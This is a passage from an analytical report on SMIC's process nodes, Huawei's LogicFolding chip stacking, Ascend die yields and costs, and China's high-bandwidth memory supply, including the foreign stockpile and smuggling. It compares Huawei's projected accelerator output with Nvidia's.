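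Measurements show that SMIC's gate pitch fell by almost 10 percent between N+2 and N+3. This does not support Tom's Hardware's earlier interpretation of TechInsights' wording, which was that SMIC had almost stopped shrinking the transistors and was gaining density mainly from the wiring. Tom's Hardware's account of the risk is better supported. Errors in the transistor layers tend to degrade a chip gradually, but yield can collapse abruptly once misalignment in the wiring exceeds what the design allows. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, the TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, also expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight metal pitch.

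These findings only partly support McGuire's description of SMIC as stuck at 7nm. The chips SMIC sells still fit the 7nm label, but the company raised its transistor density by about a fifth in one generation. The measurements agree better with Epoch AI's estimate of SMIC's density, since the measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter is about half of the 224 million on TSMC's N3P.

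### How far N+4 and N+5 could go

SMIC has published no plan for nodes after N+3. STEEL Team and colleagues project two more generations, based on the steps still available to SMIC.

For N+4, they assume that SMIC reduces the number of M0 wires that fit across a cell from five to four, which would lower the cell height from 228 to 198 nm. SMIC would also tighten the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm, close to what Intel achieved without EUV on its 10nm process. The wiring would have to shrink to match. M2 would need a pitch of about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning, so SMIC would have to use SAQP there as well. M1 would probably need SAQP too, unless SMIC accepted fewer M1 wires and less freedom in laying out circuits.

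The projected density follows directly from the smaller cell:

113.4 × (57 × 228) ÷ (54 × 198) ≈ 137.8 million transistors per mm²

That would match N5 and make N+4 SMIC's first true 5nm-class process. The calculation covers only geometry, not yield, cost or time. STEEL Team and colleagues think each change is plausible by itself, but they expect N+4 to be harder and take longer than N+3 because SMIC would have to make all the changes together. Every layer that moves to SAQP also adds work for the etching and deposition tools that CSIS found scarce at SMIC.

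N+5 would need a larger change. SMIC could move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done with its power wiring, and use the freed space to reduce the cell height to 170 nm. With a gate pitch of 53 nm, the same calculation gives 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter, still about a quarter below the density of N3P. SMIC could even space some of the wiring on the front farther apart. But it would have to thin each wafer until it could reach the transistors from behind, and align new patterns on the back with structures on the front. STEEL Team and colleagues expect this route to be much more expensive, and expect little useful shrinking after it.

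### LogicFolding: stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei has a plan to improve its chips that does not depend on finer lithography. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, its semiconductor chief, Tingbo He (2026), proposes judging progress by how quickly signals move through a system rather than by transistor size. The main technique for individual chips is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. A signal that would have crossed a long wire along the surface can instead take a short vertical connection to the other die. Shorter wires need fewer circuits to boost the signal, which travels faster and uses less energy.

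This works only if the connections between the two dies are very dense. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads on the dies directly, and in Huawei's first chip the pads are 1.5 micrometers apart. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) gives a total of about 50 million connections, of which 10 to 15 percent carry signals. Huawei has made test chips with a spacing of 1 micrometer and plans to reach 0.72 micrometers within three years.

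According to Tingbo He, LogicFolding raised density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimeter between the Kirin 9030 Pro and its successor. The starting figure looks far higher than the 113.4 million that STEEL Team and colleagues give for N+3, but both describe the same process. Huawei divides two transistors by the area of the smallest possible cell:

2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million transistors per mm²

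The STEEL measure uses a weighted average of two common circuits, which take up more room, so the figure falls from 238 million to about 174 million.

Huawei also counts the transistors in both dies but only the area of one. Its figure of 238 million works out to 119 million per layer, less than the flat chip's 155 million. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the core now covers 62.5 percent of its former area. Two full layers of that size would use 25 percent more silicon than the single layer they replaced. LogicFolding can make a chip smaller and faster, but it does not get more transistors out of a wafer, which matters for a state with a limited supply of wafers.

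The gains in power use seem more substantial. *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reports a 41 percent reduction at equal performance, without a new manufacturing process. According to TrendForce, the chip's AI unit used 66 percent less power for the same work. Most of that came from lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which cuts the energy a transistor uses each time it switches by about 58 percent. The unit could run at the lower voltage because its clock was 63 percent slower. To do the same work at that speed, it must have done about 2.7 times as much in each cycle. This suggests that Huawei saved power by adding arithmetic units as well as by shortening wires.

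The technique reached the market on October 1, 2026, in the Kirin 9050 Pro. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) reports that only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 models has that chip. A teardown by the video channel Geekerwan found less stacking of logic than the technique's name implies. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) reports that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits and appears to use N+3. The lower die holds cache memory and input-output circuits and appears to use the older N+2. Each major block still spans both dies, with execution units in the processor core sitting directly above their caches. About 80,000 vertical channels carry power and signals through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up 8 percent of its usable area. Tingbo He had described this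 first version as deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected signal paths.

Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031. STEEL Team and colleagues put the planned density at 295 million transistors per square millimeter that year, up from 215 million in 2030. They infer that an increase that large would need a third layer of logic, some access to EUV, or much finer DUV patterning. They also object to comparing stacked chips with flat ones. Counted the same way, AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks a 2nm die on a 3nm one, already reaches 460 million in 2026.

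Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in AI chips until the Ascend 990, in about 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Tingbo He argues that large AI chips will eventually need stacking because their computing capacity grows with the area of the die, while conventional packages connect memory and power only around its edge. But an AI accelerator is larger than a phone chip and uses far more power, so heat and manufacturing faults are harder to manage. Wafers can warp or be misaligned when bonded, and transistors on one wafer may be slightly faster than those on the other. Engineers also need new design software that can treat two dies as one circuit.

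Huawei's bonding method also risks wasting good dies. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, quoted by TechSoda, says Huawei bonds whole wafers together because export controls restrict the machines that place individual dies on a wafer. A fab that bonds individual dies can test them first and discard the bad ones, but when whole wafers are bonded, a good die may be attached to a faulty one. If 70 percent of the dies on each wafer worked and faults were random, only 49 percent of the stacks would have two working dies. Spare circuits could make some of the rest usable. The machines for bonding whole wafers come mainly from the Austrian company EVG, though Yang says the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech can now supply equipment for the 1.5-micrometer spacing that Huawei uses.

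## Yield, cost and supply of Ascend processor dies

If 45 percent of the dies worked, SMIC could make the logic for 200,000 Ascend accelerators from about 6,250 wafers, or roughly ten days' output at 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC keeps its real yield secret, and outsiders cannot infer it from past shipments because many of the Ascend chips now in use contain TSMC-made dies.

### How yield depends on die size

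The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. If A is the area of a die and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter, the average die has A × D defects. The share of dies with no defects at all is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² (6.65 cm²) each. At an illustrative density of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, each die would have 1.33 defects on average, and about 26 percent of dies, or exp(−1.33), would have none. CSIS estimates that roughly 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so about 21 would be free of defects. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each. A wafer holds about 143 of these, and at the same defect density 45 percent of them, or about 64, would be free of defects.

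One wafer therefore supplies the logic for 32 Ascend 950s but only ten 910Cs, partly because the 950 uses less silicon. The 64 small working dies also have about 80 percent more total area than the 21 large ones, which supports Epoch AI's explanation that Huawei shrank its dies to improve yield.

Large dies are also much more sensitive to the quality of the process:

| Defects per cm² | Phone processor (140 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) |
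|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 4% |

At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, SMIC could still sell phone processors, while a wafer of 910C dies would yield about three good ones.

The formula is only a rough guide. Real defects tend to cluster, so more dies have no defects than the formula predicts, especially when the dies are large. But a die with no defects can still miss its speed or voltage target, and one misaligned layer can ruin many dies at once.

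### Switching off faulty cores

Switching off faulty sections can rescue many accelerator dies, because much of each die consists of copies of the same core.

Suppose that such cores cover 70 percent of a 910C die and that Huawei accepts dies with one core switched off. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 35 percent of dies have exactly one defect, and in 70 percent of those cases it falls in a core. The usable yield becomes:

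26% + (0.70 × 35%) ≈ 51%

Using dies with one dead core raises the wafer's output from 21 usable dies to 41 without any change in manufacturing. Such a die still meets the full specification if the designer included a spare core; otherwise it is sold as a slower product. CSIS reports that Huawei's customers have shown little interest in slower versions, but buyers with no foreign alternative might be less selective.

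### What is known about SMIC's yields

SMIC has never disclosed its yield at 7nm or below, according to Asia Times. Yield cannot be determined from a teardown, which examines only a chip that worked. The public figures are therefore leaks or guesses rather than independent measurements.

| Date | Chips | Reported yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | SMIC 7nm | Less than a third of TSMC's | Experts cited by the Financial Times, in Asia Times |
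| Early 2024 | SMIC 7nm and 5nm | 50%, and 30–40% | Outside engineers' guesses, in Asia Times |
| Early 2025 | Ascend 910B | About 20% | Leak to CSIS |
| Early 2025 | SMIC AI chips | About 40% | Leak to the Financial Times, disputed by CSIS |
| Early 2025 | Huawei phone processors | 50–70% | Estimate given by CSIS |

The 910B contains one 665 mm² die, and the 910C contains two of the same die. The gap between the 20 and 40 percent yield figures could come entirely from what each source counted. CSIS's figure covers only dies that perform fully, and CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have included slower but usable ones. In the example above, the same wafer has a yield of 26 or 51 percent, depending on which dies are counted.

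Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found the same ambiguity in a Korean report about the 910B. Depending on the translation, four out of five processors were either unusable or only contained defects. A separate Tom's Hardware article gives a yield of about 20 percent for AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. Some of those failed chips, too, might be usable in lesser products.

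Under the yield model, CSIS's 20 percent yield for the 665 mm² 910B die implies about 0.24 harmful defects per square centimeter. At that density, 71 percent of 140 mm² phone processors would work. A phone-chip yield of 50 percent would imply a yield of only 4 percent for the 910B. The two leaks are therefore compatible only if SMIC's phone-chip yield was around 71 percent, close to the top of CSIS's range.

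For comparison, CSIS reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's AI dies had no defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020. Nvidia's die was larger than the Ascend die, at 826 mm², so this yield implies only about 0.11 defects per square centimeter, less than half the density implied by SMIC's 20 percent yield.

These leaks also describe an older process. SMIC made the 910B on N+2, while Epoch AI places the 950 on N+3, which has finer wiring and less room for error. Accounts from 2026 are pessimistic but give no percentages. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) reports that analysts consider SMIC's 7nm yields weak. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects low yields on large dies and concludes that N+3 will not be viable for data-center AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was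 already mass-producing one version of the 950 by then, so SMIC can make such chips on N+3 in some quantity. TechInsights may still be right that they are inefficient to produce.

The most optimistic claim, a yield of 60 to 70 percent at 5nm, came from an online tipster. Wccftech reports that another leaker's source in China said the figure was made up.

SMIC's accounts are only indirect evidence of its yields. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) links 7nm yields to a fall in SMIC's gross margin from 22.0 to 19.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reports that SMIC's net profit in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly triple that of a year earlier. Higher yields might have contributed, but so might higher prices and strong demand for SMIC's older chips.

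### From wafer price to die cost

The cost of a working die depends on the wafer price and the number of good dies that share it:

cost per good die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

In early 2024, the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 7nm and 5nm products, according to Asia Times. SMIC has since raised its wafer prices, but it does not publish its 7nm wafer price. If TSMC charged $10,000 for a wafer and SMIC charged 50 percent more, an SMIC wafer would cost $15,000.

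If a wafer yields 64 good dies, each 950 die would cost about $234, and the two in each accelerator would cost about $470. At the wafer price assumed for TSMC and the same yield, the two dies would cost about $310, so SMIC's premium adds only about $160 per accelerator. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, sells for about $20,000. Even at 0.5 defects per square centimeter, the two dies would cost about $1,600, or 8 percent of that price.

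At CSIS's figure of 16 good dies per wafer, the two dies in a 910C would cost about $1,900 together, which is a lot for a phone processor but tolerable for an expensive accelerator in short supply. This weakens the objection from Tom's Hardware, which doubted that the 910B's yield could be as low as 20 percent because production would make no financial sense.

Packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory, adds further losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived it, and a failure can waste two good dies along with the memory. If the 950 had the same survival rate, the logic cost per finished accelerator would rise from $470 to about $625. A state might also pay more than the wafer price suggests, because SMIC's thinner margins could mean it absorbs some of the cost of failed dies.

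### How many wafers Ascend needs

Because each 950 contains two dies, 200,000 accelerators need 400,000 good ones:

400,000 ÷ 64 = 6,250 wafers

If a quarter of the packages failed, SMIC would need about 8,300 wafers. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, it would need about 21,000, not counting packaging losses. Even that is about a month's output at 20,000 wafers a month.

CSIS estimated that SMIC was making 20,000 7nm wafers a month in early 2025 and reported a target of 50,000 by year-end. To reach that target, SMIC bought unused American tools from two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, and took more from a Huawei fab in Dongguan. The shipment included inspection equipment, and SMIC's shortage of this equipment had also limited its yield.

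It is unclear how much of the expansion took place. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they considered conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one or two years.

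Installed capacity can exceed output while a fab is still bringing new machines into use. Weak demand is a less likely explanation, since SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James. That figure includes SMIC's older processes, so the advanced lines may have run at a different rate.

Even the lower estimate would be enough for Huawei's current plans. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would need about 2.1 million dies. At 64 good dies per wafer, those dies would take about 33,000 wafers, or 14 percent of a year's output at 20,000 wafers a month. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, they would take almost half of that output. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that memory, not logic, limits Huawei's production for now.

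Huawei also needs these SMIC wafers for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and Cambricon wants more of them for its own AI chips. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors are smaller and so made better business sense at its yields.

A government could overrule that preference, but an embargo would also increase demand for SMIC's capacity. TSMC still makes chips for Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used shell companies to obtain network switches and data-center processors from TSMC. If the coalition cut off these supplies, SMIC would have to make replacements on the same lines it uses for Ascend.

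### A second supplier

SMIC may not remain China's only source of 7nm-class wafers. Huali, the contract chipmaking arm of Hua Hong Group, has been preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai with Huawei's help, according to Dawn. Huali planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, another Chinese AI chip designer, was already using the line for prototypes.

STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, reports that Hua Hong Grace, Huali's sister company, had completed its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali by September. Dawn reports that when Hua Hong Grace announced the takeover plan, it also said it would raise 7.56 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, for upgrades and research at Huali.

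At the example's yield, 3,000 wafers a month would provide logic for 96,000 Ascend 950s. Huali will probably start well below that, because a license transfers the instructions for a process but not the experience of running it. CSIS notes that engineers improve yield by experimenting and watching the results, so yield improves slowly on a low-volume line.

Huawei may have further capacity of its own. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that three plants dedicated to Huawei could together exceed SMIC's existing output on similar lines. Huawei denied planning its own plants, but Patel and colleagues believe it owns and operates them.

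### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei built much of its recent Ascend supply from a stockpile of foreign-made dies. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several 910C samples and concluded that TSMC had made their logic dies. Unlike the yield figures, this finding rests on physical evidence, but a few samples cannot establish what share of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies.

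Huawei obtained the dies through intermediaries, in violation of US export controls. Particle News identifies one intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and says TSMC stopped supplying it after a diverted die was discovered. CSIS puts the number of dies at more than two million, while Patel and colleagues put it above 2.9 million and call the stockpile a "die bank".

That bank held enough dies for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate shipments of 507,000 units in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. These chips contained at most about 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of 910Cs failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.8 million, still below the bank's 2.9 million. SMIC did make some Ascend dies in those years, but how many cannot be determined from the shipment totals.

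Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That figure included dies in inventory and relied on Huawei's internal yield estimates.

Training a large model on 910Bs or 910Cs shows that Huawei's chip design, software and networks can handle the work. But the chips may contain dies made by TSMC, which an outside state could not replace under an embargo. Only inspecting the chips, or checking reliable records of where they came from, could rule that out.

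A model trained on Ascend 950s would be better evidence of what SMIC can supply. The 950 uses a different, smaller die, so Huawei cannot build it from the 910B dies in its stockpile. But the cluster might still depend on TSMC for the switches that connect the accelerators and the processors that manage them.

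## High-bandwidth memory and Huawei's total output

SMIC can probably make more Ascend processor dies than Huawei can use, because every accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. Only about 240,000 of them will contain Chinese-made HBM.

### Why training needs fast memory

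During training, an accelerator's memory holds the model's parameters, the latest correction to each one, and running averages that steady those corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for these, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 TB, more than the combined memory of eleven Ascend 950DTs with 144 GB each. The intermediate results of the calculation need additional memory.

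Memory also has to be fast. The 950DT can do 10^15 8-bit operations per second but read only 4 × 10^12 bytes per second from its HBM, so it must perform 250 operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. The large matrix multiplications in training usually do that many, because a chip can read a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Updating the parameters takes only a few operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of that step.

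Generating text depends even more on memory speed, because a model produces one token at a time and must reread its active parameters for each one. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, so this part of training needs fast memory too. Memory capacity can be just as limiting. Meituan reported that memory was the main bottleneck when it trained LongCat-2.0 on accelerators with less than 80 GB each.

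### From memory wafer to finished stack

HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, often eight or twelve high. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches deep holes into a DRAM wafer and fills them with copper, which will carry data up and down the stack. It then glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to about 50 micrometers, and cuts it into dies. Finally, it stacks the dies and joins them with solder bumps.

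A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a probability s of working and connecting properly, a stack of n layers has a yield of:

stack yield = s^n

If 97 percent of layers succeed, 78 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 69 percent of twelve-layer stacks. Testing dies before stacking removes many bad ones, but bonding can still damage good ones.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main domestic source of HBM. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who put the yield of its HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at 20 to 30 percent. They put the yield at SK Hynix, the market leader, at around 70 percent. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), from a Hungarian hardware site, splits CXMT's figure into about 30 percent for making the memory dies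 and 70 percent for the later steps:

0.30 × 0.70 = 21%

CXMT's stacks have eight layers, each with about 3,000 copper channels. A 70 percent yield for stacking eight layers means that about 96 percent of layers succeed. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work. If the split between die and stacking yields is right, though, CXMT loses more memory making the dies than stacking them.

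Packaging causes further losses, since one failure can waste all four of a 950DT's memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of 910C packages survive.

### Epoch AI's supply model

Epoch AI starts with the memory wafers and works forward to finished chips. In outline, the calculation is:

accelerators = memory wafers × usable GB per wafer × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ GB per accelerator

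Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a new wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so chips completed in 2026 come from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when its output was well below 30,000 a month. Counting the full 30,000 for the whole year would make the result four times as large. Epoch AI also includes XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, at a tenth of CXMT's HBM output.

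It then applies yield estimates and assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. Finally, it divides by the memory in each chip. Epoch AI assumes that this year's 950DTs are the 96 GB version, because that version probably uses eight-layer stacks, while the 144 GB version probably needs twelve layers. The result is about 240,000 chips, which contain 960,000 stacks.

Huawei's other chips use different memory. The H100-equivalents in each row below are derived from Epoch AI's total and its conversion method, in which a 950 equals about 0.5 H100s and a 910C about 0.8.

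| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of that, and would be only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The chips with Chinese-made HBM amount to about 0.5 percent. Still, 240,000 950DTs would fill almost five 50,000-chip clusters, the size Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider for a K3-scale run.

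Those clusters would have to compete with other uses. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs to run finished models and has no current plan to train on them. That order would take half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei's rivals also need HBM. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

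### Checks against other evidence

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's own count of more than 1,000 910C supernodes deployed by September. If each holds 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000, which is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025.

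Huawei's expected revenue suggests a total below 1.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives a forecast of roughly $12 billion for the year. According to TrendForce, a 950PR cost around 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) at the start of 2026 and a 910C around 90,000 yuan (about $13,500). At those prices, and at Epoch AI's assumed $20,000 for a 950DT, the mix in the table would bring in about $19 billion. The forecast was based on orders Huawei had already received, so later sales could explain part of the gap. Discounts for large customers or chips Huawei kept for its own cloud could also explain part of it, or the 1.5 million figure may be too high.

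The 950DT's output is less certain. An older press report on the forum SemiWiki gave a production goal of about 100,000 units, while Epoch AI's figure is 320,000. The chip has reached customers, but the following reports don't show that Huawei has made hundreds of thousands. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a cluster in Shanghai, opened in September with room for 1,024 of the chips, and another in Shantou that began operating in November. Huawei Cloud began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters overseas on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

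News about CXMT also makes it harder to believe that 240,000 of these chips will have Chinese HBM by the end of the year. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months. If Epoch AI's five-month allowance is right, a wafer CXMT started in November would not become part of an accelerator until about April 2027. The 950DTs Huawei finishes in 2026 must therefore use CXMT's early small-scale output, another type of Chinese HBM, or foreign memory. Huawei has not disclosed where its memory comes from, according to TrendForce.

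Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's 2026 total would fall only from 880,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents. The difference would be much larger for an outside state, because it would begin an embargo with almost no proven production of accelerators that use domestic HBM.

CXMT's memory may also be too slow for the 950DT, which needs 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks to reach its specified 4 TB/s. HBM3E is fast enough, but one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's version was closer in testing to SK Hynix's older HBM3, which runs at about 0.8 TB/s per stack. Four stacks at that speed would give the 950DT about a fifth less bandwidth than specified, which would slow some parts of training but not prevent it.

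### The foreign stockpile

Chinese firms bought most of their foreign HBM just before US controls took full effect. The United States announced the controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million overall. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

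Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and used about 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million could supply another 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it assumes that smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, which brings the total to the 430,000 910Cs in its estimate for 2026.

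Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. If they were right, Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is too high by up to 340,000 H100-equivalents, almost two-fifths of the total. In both estimates, the stockpile cannot support production for much longer.

The leftover stacks also suit only older chips. Most are 16 GB HBM2E stacks, while the 96 GB 950DT needs faster 24 GB stacks. An outside state could still train on the 910Cs it had already built with these stacks, and chips accumulated over several years matter more once the frontier stops advancing.

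### Smuggling

Smuggled HBM can be as good as the memory in Nvidia's chips, so it has fewer technical drawbacks than the stockpile or CXMT's early products. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with HBM packaged beside chips that did not work. They believed this route had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it and the companies' revenues returned to normal, but thought other routes might exist.

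Epoch AI estimates the flow of smuggled HBM by converting unusually high revenue at the same two companies into gigabytes at $15 each, but calls the result highly speculative. Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers increasingly seek HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times as much, which supports the view that smuggling continues.

No plausible amount of smuggling would close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

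A single training cluster needs far less memory. Fifty thousand 950DTs with 96 GB each would take 250,000 stacks if 20 percent of packages failed. That is about 2 percent of the pre-2025 stockpile and would cost roughly $90 million at Epoch AI's price. A government could afford several times that for one important project. An embargo that stopped 95 percent of a large smuggling trade could therefore keep Huawei's total output low and still let through enough memory for a cluster.

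### Using slower memory instead

Huawei has already developed an accelerator without HBM, the 950PR. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT but probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Its memory holds 128 GB but has a bandwidth of only 1.6 TB/s, 40 percent of the 950DT's. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage when a model reads the user's prompt before answering. Prefill processes many tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it reads from memory.

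Patel and colleagues reject LPDDR as unsuitable for modern reinforcement learning and large-scale inference. Both generate large amounts of text, which might take a 950PR two and a half times as long as a 950DT. The objection is weaker for pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. A 950PR has to do 625 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. An H100 needs about 590, since it has more than twice the memory speed but also twice the arithmetic speed. The 950PR might therefore handle the large matrix multiplications in pre-training about as efficiently as an H100, but at half the speed.

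A lab could in principle pre-train a model on 950PRs and save its 950DTs for reinforcement learning. That would make 750,000 more chips available for training in 2026. But the ratio of arithmetic to memory speed is only a rough guide, and it doesn't measure how well the chips exchange data. Memory shortages can also affect the 950PR. Its price rose from around 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 during 2026, according to TrendForce.

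### What domestic memory could support by 2030

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to grow quickly from its small base. These are its median estimates for an industry with no stockpile and no smuggling:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers for HBM, per month at year-end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 65% |
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM, in H100-equivalents | about 120,000 | about 1 million |
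| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |

The two leads multiply, so Nvidia's overall advantage falls from almost 200 times to about 100 times. Huawei would still produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, and Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei. Measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, Huawei's share would be 3.2 percent.

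Yield has the most direct effect on these numbers. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70 percent, each wafer would provide 2.8 times as much usable memory. The estimates treat HBM as the only limit on Huawei's output. If SMIC or the packaging plants fell behind, Huawei would make fewer chips than the memory supply allowed.

A government that cared mainly about training could get more from the same wafers. If it gave Huawei all of CXMT's HBM in 2028, Huawei's supply would rise by almost half. It could also tell Huawei to put less memory in each chip. The planned 960DT will have 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and Huawei plans to double performance with each generation. The same 288 GB would supply three 950DTs with 96 GB each, which together would do one and a half times as much arithmetic as one 960DT.

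With both changes, Huawei could make about 4.4 million 950DTs in 2028 instead of a million 960s, for a total of about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. At 64 good dies per wafer, their logic dies would take about 138,000 SMIC wafers, less than a year's output at 20,000 a month. But Huawei would have to package more than four times as many accelerators, and its customers would have to connect them.

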